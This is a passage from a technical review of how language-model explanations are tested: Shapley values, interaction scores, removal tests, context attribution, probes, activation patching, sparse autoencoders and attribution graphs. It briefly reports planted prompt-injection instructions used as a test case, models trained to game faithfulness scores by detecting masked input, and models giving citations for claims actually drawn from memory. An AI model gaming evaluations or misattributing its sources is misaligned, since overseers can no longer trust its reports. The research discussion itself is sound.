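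The "not bad" table gives a similar example for text. Suppose a second model's actual scores were those in the Shapley column. Its Shapley values would also be 1.5 and −0.5. Deleting "bad" lowers the first model's score by 2 but raises the second model's by 0.5, and a user can't tell from the Shapley values which model they have.

This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the models causing the problem occur in practice. In a very simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the score disagreed with the actual slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well each method's scores predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated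 Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

None of these datasets contained text, and the theorem is about inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly settle what we can learn from Shapley values about deletions, although the example above shows that they can mislead. The theorem also doesn't rule out reliable explanations for users who know more about the model. If they know it is linear, the usual methods recover it exactly. Gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes, but this helps little with text, where the smallest real change is a different token.

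*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when it could be any decision tree. This is consistent with the good result for gradients, because we can infer very little about a function's behavior elsewhere from its slope at one point.

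Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. They calculate how many runs a user needs to learn whether a feature matters at all. Suppose that the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1 per cent change in the output when the input varies by up to 5 per cent. By their formula, five random runs will detect the effect of a single feature about 92 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Detecting the effect of ten features varying together more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. This is good advice for narrow questions, but it doesn't help much with an open question like "why did the model say that?", which highlighting seemed to answer.

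### Scoring groups of words

Another reply is to give scores to groups of words as well as to single words. The interaction between two words is whatever their separate effects leave unexplained:

f(not bad) − f(not) − f(bad) + f(empty) = 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5

The explanation now has three numbers: −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +5 for having both. Together they reproduce all four scores exactly. Each word's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of the 5.

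The difficulty is that a text of n words has 2^n subsets, which is about a million for 20 words and about 10^30 for 100. A complete list of interactions is as long as a complete table of the model's outputs, so it explains something only if nearly all the entries are close to zero. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs, but even a limit of five words per subset leaves more than 79 million subsets. Until recently, methods that went through every subset could handle only about 20 inputs.

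*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended this to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides carefully chosen combinations of words so that each important group leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs, then identifies the groups with an algorithm that engineers use to recover messages sent over a noisy line. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores even though both are negative words, while SPEX identifies the two as an interacting pair.

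Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each text. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 per cent better than methods that give each word a single score. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the three sentences in its most important group of three were the ones human annotators had marked as necessary. That agreement is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that the explanation is plausible to people than that it is faithful to how the model works.

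Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The four words together are stronger evidence for this than "trolley" alone, but the explanation is still an interpretation of those words.

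SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs per explanation, which is a lot for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten after noticing that important groups tend to be built from smaller important groups. When they dropped one member from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80 per cent of the time on average. They tested this on 40 examples from two tasks and used SPEX to find the groups, so the pattern may not hold where SPEX works badly.

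Decision trees learn this kind of structure well because they split the data on one word and then on another within each branch. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on randomly masked texts, trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, with models that included two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, it predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than an additive model. The advantage grew with more runs because the additive model stopped improving. Butler and colleagues used roughly 5,000 to 20,000 runs for a 300-word text, so even the more efficient method takes considerable time.

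*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extends this idea with ProxySHAP, which can compute many kinds of interaction score from the trees and then corrects for the trees' errors. The accuracy of the scores still depends on how well the trees approximate the model, and tuning the trees properly adds considerable computation.

These methods address the objection that single-word scores ignore context, at least for masked versions of the text, though those versions are out of distribution for most language models. They still require choosing a definition, because Shapley interactions, Banzhaf interactions and the plain difference used above can all assign different numbers to the same group. Their explanations are also harder to read than highlighting. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 interaction terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of their explanations.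 That is far fewer than 2^300 but still a lot for a person to look through, and Kang and colleagues concede that doing so by hand can be slow.

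## Testing explanations by removing parts of the input

If certain words led a model to its answer, removing them should change the answer. Most tests of explanations that highlight words use this idea, but the results are hard to interpret. The model may give the same answer without the words because it finds the same fact in another sentence or recalls it from training. Gaps in the text may also disrupt the model and change its answer, regardless of which words were removed.

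### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the idea into two scores. Let x be the input, r the words that an explanation picks out, and m the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose when it read the whole of x:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the highlighted words, and 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the words are removed, 0.6, and sufficiency is the drop when only they are kept, 0.1. High comprehensiveness is good because it shows that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because those words alone nearly preserve the prediction.

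Most methods score every word rather than selecting a set, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and averaged the results. For comparison, they also ranked the words at random. The table gives their figures for a BERT-based classifier tested on film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs.

| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
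|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME scores best in every column, but this is less impressive because LIME computes its scores much as the test does, by deleting words and recording how the prediction changes. On e-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words. But an e-SNLI input has only 16 tokens on average, so the top 10 per cent is one or two words, and much of the sufficiency score reflects how a classifier responds to an almost empty text.

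### A fact stated twice

Suppose a document about a bridge has three sentences. Sentence A gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened, sentence B mentions a plaque with the same date, and sentence C describes the colour of the towers. A model is asked what year the bridge opened. It gives "1932" a probability of 0.95 if it sees A, B or both, and 0.05 if it sees only C.

| Sentences named by the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
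|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0 |

An explanation that names A gets a perfect sufficiency score, because A alone fully supports the answer. It also gets the worst comprehensiveness score in the table, because the model uses B when A is missing. An explanation that names the colour of the towers gets the same comprehensiveness score. Deleting one sentence at a time would suggest that neither A nor B mattered. The Shapley values of A and B would be 0.45 each.

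Suppose the model copies the year from A and uses B only when A is missing. Then A is the true explanation, but "A and B" gets better scores. Further deletions would not expose this mistake, because a model that copied from B and used A only when B was missing would give the same probabilities for every combination of sentences.

Real documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long illustrated documents for repeated statements of the facts tested by benchmark questions. For 19.5 per cent of the 154 questions in their main sample, the fact also appeared outside the location that the benchmark lists as correct. Repetition was most common in financial reports, affecting 14 of 26 questions in a larger pooled sample, because the same figure tends to appear in several statements and again in the summary.

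They then hid parts of the documents for questions that had copies of the needed fact and that four models had answered correctly. When they hid only the official location, each model still answered 76 to 94 per cent of its questions correctly. When they hid every copy they knew of, this fell to 20 to 53 per cent. So for roughly half of these answers, a tester who hid only one location would have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small (25 to 32 questions per model), and a language model did the annotation, though two people rechecked 60 questions and largely agreed with it.

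Hiding every copy of a fact at once is a better test of whether an answer depends on it. This requires finding all the copies, and as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, it still can't show which copy the model read.

### Text with holes in it

Deleting words can also change the meaning of the text that remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence removes the fact about where Charlie lives, but it also makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. The model's response reflects both changes.

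Text with words removed is out of distribution for a model trained on complete text. DeYoung and colleagues found that one classifier, which read reports of medical trials, was more confident by 0.14 when it saw only the words with the largest gradients than when it saw the whole report. The rest of the report may have contained contrary evidence, but it is at least as likely that the fragments disrupted the model's normal processing. The difference in confidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

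Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed retraining image classifiers after removing pixels. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, any loss of accuracy had to come from lost information. Even after they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels at random, a new network classified about 64 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, against about 77 per cent for intact ones. Much of the drop in accuracy in an ordinary removal test may therefore occur because the network wasn't trained on altered images. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better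 than a random ranking at finding the pixels whose removal lowered the new network's accuracy.

The retrained network, however, is different from the one that needed explaining, and it learns its own way of doing the task from whatever information remains. In the bridge example, a network retrained without sentence A would learn to rely on B, so retraining makes the problem of repeated facts worse. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, because it must be repeated for every explanation method and every fraction of the input removed.

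In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 16 datasets. In half of each batch, they masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all. The resulting model classified ordinary text about as well as before, and a statistical test on its activations found little sign that masked inputs were abnormal for it. A tester can therefore mask the words an explanation highlights and run the same model that is being explained. Explanation methods that score words by masking them did particularly well on these models, as one would expect given that the models were trained on masked text.

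Masked training lets the tester examine the original model instead of a replacement, but most language models haven't been trained this way. Madsen and colleagues later trained Steerling-8B with masks from the start. Training on random masks also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle the masks an explanation produces, which may remove all the evidence at once. And a model trained with masks will still answer from sentence B when sentence A is missing.

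A developer can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly increased models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the predictions or the highlighting on ordinary text. This works because a model can tell fragments from complete texts and treat them differently. For example, a model could drop its original answer whenever it detects that the highlighted words are missing, and keep that answer whenever it sees only those words. Its scores would be almost perfect, even if the highlighting were arbitrary. A removal score therefore means little if somebody has trained the model to do well on it.

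### Randomising the weights

Some researchers test explanations by changing the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier trained on ImageNet and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step, they recomputed the heat map meant to explain the classification and measured how closely it resembled the original. Randomising the weights removed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed.

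Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. These maps are attractive because they trace the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector produces similar maps without access to the network.

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". They trained networks to memorise these labels with over 95 per cent accuracy, but the networks did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced maps that looked like sensible explanations. With Integrated Gradients, for instance, the shape of a handwritten digit remained visible, largely because the method multiplies its result by the input.

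Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves little, because random colours that change on every run would pass easily. The experiments used images, where people can recognise an outline and mistake it for the reason behind a prediction. With text, people could make the same mistake when highlighting always falls on nouns and adjectives.

### The dispute over attention weights

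In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against using attention weights as explanations, which is tempting because the model already computes them. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer that weights the words before the output. On most datasets, the attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effects of deleting each word.

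Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the output almost unchanged, allowing a change of at most 0.01 for classification. They often found such weights, which means that the same network could have attended to quite different words and given the same answer. They concluded that the original weights could not be the reason for that answer.

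Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights. A fairer test would be to train a whole model to attend differently and make the same predictions. On some datasets, such models were harder to obtain than the earlier results suggested.

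They also tested whether attention was useful at all by forcing the network to weight all words equally. On a set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the attention weights there could hardly have mattered. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Finally, they transferred the learned attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. That network did better with the transferred weights than with weights it learned itself, so the transferred weights contained information about which words were useful.

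The two papers partly concern different claims. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention identifies the reason for a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it enough for attention to offer one reasonable account among several. For someone who wants to know how removing a word would change a prediction, the more important result is that attention weights agree only weakly with the effects of deleting words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments don't overturn it. Neither paper settles the matter for transformers, which have many attention heads in many layers.

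### When methods disagree

Explanation methods scored very differently on the trial reports in ERASER. Doctors had marked the passages that supported each conclusion, and DeYoung and colleagues scored each method by how consistently it ranked the marked words above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Attention scored 0.506, gradients 0.016 and LIME 0.014, while a random ranking scored 0.014. The scores all come from the same network and the same reports, so attention must have picked out very different words from the other methods.

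A doctor would have found the attention highlighting much more convincing. Yet removing the words with the most attention had no more effect than removing random words (comprehensiveness scores of −0.002 and −0.001). Removing the words ranked highest by gradients did slightly better, at 0.046. The network was poor at this task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that removal scores differ little for weak models, so these scores don't establish which method was right.

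Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, also found that popular explanation methods often disagree. The data scientists they interviewed tended to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb, and without a true explanation to consult, they seem to have had few alternatives.

### Tracing a statement to the documents behind it

Many people use language models to answer questions about documents and want to know which passage led to a given statement. ContextCite looks for passages that influenced the statement. These may differ from the passages that support it, because a model can misread a passage it uses, or make a statement without using a passage that supports it.

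The method treats each sentence of the supplied documents as one unit and works on a response that the model has already written. It keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, discards the rest, and computes the probability p that the model would still give the statement. After doing this 32 times or more, it fits a linear formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ w(i) · v(i), summed over all sentences i

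Here v(i) is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it didn't, b is a constant, and the weight w(i) is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, tends to set most weights to exactly zero, which is why so few runs can be enough. If a statement depends on k sentences out of d, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k times the logarithm of d. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response.

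Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite's scores by removing the top-ranked sentences and by checking whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random removals. On articles, news stories and questions that required several documents, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on gradients, attention, similarity of meaning, or removing one sentence at a time. Averaged attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini. Scoring individual words worked less well than scoring sentences, possibly because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

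The ContextCite paper also reports a test in which the cause was known. The researchers planted instructions in the documents, and these instructions made the model give a response chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than a removal score, though a command that takes over the whole response is an unusually easy cause to find.

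In the bridge example, the log odds are about 2.9 when either sentence is present and −2.9 when neither is. An ordinary linear fit to random removals gives A and B a weight of about 2.9 each, so this method finds both sentences, unlike removing one at a time. But the formula also implies that deleting A alone would lower the log odds by 2.9, when in fact they would not change. With more copies, the method may find none of them. If five sentences state the same fact, only one random removal in 32 will take out all five, on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest checking the formula on a few removals not used in the fit.

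The ContextCite paper also notes that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may follow from the first, which is already in the context. ContextCite might then find no source for the age, even though the birth year came from a document.

Thirty-two extra runs per response is a lot for a busy service. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced the cost with a method called AT2. It performs random removals on a set of training examples only, and uses them to learn how far to trust each attention head. For a new response, a source's score is

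score(s) = Σ θ(h) · A(h, s), summed over all heads h

where A(h, s) is the attention that head h pays to source s, and θ(h) is the learned coefficient for that head. In a football report, one head of Phi-3.5-mini concentrated on the distances of the field goals that the model was listing, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging such heads together buries the useful one. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many removals for every response, at a fraction of the cost.

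This partly reconciles the two sides of the attention dispute, since some heads are informative even though attention as a whole is unreliable. However, AT2 learns to predict the effects of removal, so it has any flaws that removal has as a measure of influence.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, warn that the usual scores favour methods that resemble the scoring test. With Qwen3-8B on the question set TyDi QA, AttriBoT, which approximates removing one source at a time, did far better than ContextCite when the test removed the single top source (99.8 against 61.7). ContextCite, which is fitted to predict the effects of random removals, was slightly better at predicting them (0.96 against 0.94). But with Llama 3 8B, ContextCite did better on both tests.

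### Facts the model already knew

A document may state a fact that the model also learned in training. If deleting the passage that states it doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the passage, or it may have used it but could have produced the same answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected ContextCite to identify answers from memory by finding no source for them in the document. Later tests suggest that it can't do this reliably.

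Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts to control what the models had learned. They then asked 1,987 questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages differently before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also used the attribution scores to predict which passages a model had trained on. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

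The low agreement is hard to interpret by itself. A model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage that states it, in which case a faithful score should fall. Trinh and colleagues treat stability as desirable because they want to credit passages for the knowledge they contain. The guessing test also has a weakness, because some of the left-out material may have been in the models' original training data.

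Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts instead of deleting them. They gave six models questions with retrieved passages and asked for answers with citations. When an answer contained a number or date from the passages, they changed that value to a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false value was using the passages, while one that repeated the original was answering from memory.

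Between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that could be classified came from memory. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory still carried a citation, so readers would have had no reason to suspect them.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could identify these claims. They measured the chance that the scores would rank a claim from memory above one from the passages, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model they tried it with. The interval is wide, from 0.41 to 0.61, because only 35 of that model's 426 classified claims came from memory. Their explanation for the near-chance score is that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer, whereas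 a false date forces the model to answer from either the passage or its memory.

The most successful signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages. They averaged 0.79 across the six models, which was still not accurate enough to make flagging suspect citations worthwhile when missed claims and false alarms counted equally. These signals mostly detect whether a model can recall a fact without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values that way, but for 191 of them it gave the altered passage's value when it was shown that passage.

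AttriWiki, the pipeline in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026), first tests which facts a model has memorized. It then builds paired examples in which the model can use only the context or only its memory. This gives reliable labels for the source of each answer, but a model answering a real question usually has both sources available.

Replacing facts also has limits. The rate of answers from memory depended on how false the new value was. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 per cent for dates moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 per cent for dates moved by 120 to 200. A model may also process a passage but reject it as implausible, which the test counts as an answer from memory. Qwen2.5-14B's answers pointed out the conflict in about a quarter of all cases, giving both the altered value and the one from memory and objecting to the source. The test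 shows whether a model follows the passage or its memory when the two conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree.

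## Explanations drawn from a model's internal activations

Removing words from a prompt can show that an answer depended on them, but not what the model did with them. Researchers study the model's activations to find that out. Activations contain much information that any one prediction doesn't need, so an explanation based on them has to show that the model used the information, not just that it was present.

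### Information that a model has but does not use

Suppose researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to find out whether a model keeps track of singular and plural nouns. They run the model on many sentences, save the activation vector h at one layer and position, and label each vector by hand. Then they fit a vector v and a constant b so that

p(singular) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + b)))

is close to 1 for singular nouns and close to 0 for plural ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information is in the activations.

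To continue "The dog" with "is", a model needs information about whether the noun is singular or plural. It doesn't need that information to continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", which is the right form for one dog or several. Suppose the final vector has only two numbers, (2, 1) for one dog and (2, −1) for several, and the learned vector for "barking" is (1.5, 0). The logit for "barking" is then 3 in both cases. A probe that reads the second number always identifies correctly whether there is one dog or several, but that number doesn't affect that logit. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe shows only that someone can decode the information.

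A large neural network used as a probe could learn grammar on its own from vectors that contain every word of a sentence. Its accuracy would then reflect what the probe learned more than what the model represents. This is one reason researchers tend to use simple linear probes.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its activations. For example, a researcher might use the prompts "Paris is in the country of" and "Tokyo is in the country of", assuming each city is one token so that the positions line up. She runs the model on the Tokyo prompt and saves the vector at "Tokyo" after layer 12. She then runs the model on the Paris prompt, replaces the vector at "Paris" after layer 12 with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as normal.

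To measure the effect, she subtracts the logit for "Japan" from the logit for "France". Suppose the difference is 4 in the Paris run, −5 in the Tokyo run, and −3.2 in the patched run:

effect = (4 − (−3.2)) / (4 − (−5)) = 7.2 / 9 = 0.8

The swap produced 80 per cent of the full change. The other 20 per cent is probably missing because attention heads in the first 12 layers had already copied some information about Paris to later positions. A researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and position to map where the model holds the relevant information at each stage.

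Patching intervenes on the model itself, so a large effect is good evidence that the vector mattered. But it doesn't show which information in the vector mattered, because the vector at "Tokyo" also carries information about the city's language, its continent and much else. The RAVEL benchmark, described and used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), therefore requires a more selective edit. After the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

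A small effect is harder to interpret, because a model can hold the same information in two places and use one when a researcher changes the other. The patched run is also out of distribution to some extent, since the model does not normally have Tokyo's vector at one position and traces of Paris at the others.

Researchers often want to patch only part of a vector, such as its component along one direction. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can mislead. A toy network illustrates the problem. It takes a number x, computes the internal numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third number, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

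A researcher could run the network on x = 1 and patch in the component from a run on x = −1, along the direction in which the first two numbers increase together. This lowers both numbers by 1 and gives (0, −1, 1), so the output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The network also outputs −1 for x = −1, so the researcher would naturally conclude that the network stores x along this direction. But the network normally uses neither of these numbers to compute its answer. The first number differs between the runs, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second, which changes the output.

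Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, under this definition, explanations that everybody finds reasonable would also count as illusions. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The toy network can't show how often the problem occurs, but it does show that a successful patch is not enough to verify an explanation when someone has searched for the direction that makes the patch succeed. In the toy network, patching the first two numbers separately would have revealed the mistake, since neither patch changes the output.

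### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ z(j) · d(j), summed over all features j

Here d(j) is the direction of feature j, z(j) is how active it is, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector while keeping nearly all the z(j) at zero. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than their activation vectors have numbers by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a model whose vectors have 2,304 numbers. In one setting, about 160 features were active at a time.

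The features come without names, so a language model usually reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "measurements and quantities". A second language model then uses the label to guess which new texts activate the feature. Researchers normally check that the features rebuild the vector and that the labels predict when the features are active. Neither check covers what the rest of the model does with the features. A label may also describe something that merely tends to accompany what activates the feature, and Šekrst and Geld note that such a label can fail when the texts change.

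*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that features from two autoencoders can have similar directions but respond to different texts, or respond to similar texts but have different directions, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every vector perfectly. Researchers have to measure separately how removing a feature changes the model's output.

#### The test against random baselines

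Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the vectors but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK found 43 per cent of the features, and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild vectors fairly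 well using the wrong features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values and trained the directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has discovered the model's features, these restricted versions should score badly.

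| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of guesses from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen version came closest to matching ordinary autoencoders in reconstruction and editing, and its directions aren't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its total length. With strictly fixed directions, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed encoder, the figures were 0.60 and 0.63, so ordinary autoencoders clearly learn something that these two versions don't.

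The concept-detection result is harder to dismiss. At one setting, the single best feature from an autoencoder with strictly random directions detected concepts as well as the best feature from an ordinary one (0.70 each, where guessing would give 0.50). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead and found a similar problem. Features from the randomised model scored about as well for interpretability as those from a trained model, so the interpretability score fails a version of the weight-randomisation check.

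Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself. That seems right, particularly given TopK's success on the simpler artificial data. One response is to test the scores before trusting them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this on artificial activations, using 35 trained autoencoders, several spoiled ones with random or shuffled weights, and a "perfect oracle" that has the true features built in. A score that doesn't distinguish the oracle from the spoiled versions is no use for judging autoencoders on a real model.

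### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. Attribution graphs are meant to show this. Researchers at Anthropic train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks that imitates them using sparse features. They run it on a single prompt, holding the attention weights at the values the original model computed, and add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, then delete the weak arrows.

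Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 on a two-step question, which asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph for Claude Haiku 3.5 ran from Dallas through a "Texas" feature to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also used graphs to compare how a model adds two numbers with how it says it adds them.

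The intervention makes the Dallas explanation convincing, because a wrong graph would probably have predicted an effect that did not appear. However, Šekrst and Geld point out that the features belong to the replacement model. Developers judge that model by how well its outputs match the original's, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Intervening on the original model reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the researchers still use the replacement's features to choose what to change.

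The graph also leaves some of the computation unexplained, and represents those parts as error terms. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Each graph takes a person considerable time to interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

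### When several explanations pass the same test

Even if a mechanism passes every causal test, other mechanisms might pass them too. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

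Some researchers first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour, and then work out what the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its steps. Méloux and colleagues also found that several algorithms could fit the same network, and that one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

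For example, suppose a network keeps three numbers, A, B and C, in separate neurons and sums them at the output. One researcher thinks it first adds A and B, then adds C. Another thinks it first adds B and C, then adds A. Each tests their theory by running the network on 2, 3 and 4 and replacing the supposed subtotal with the one from a run on 5, 1 and 8.

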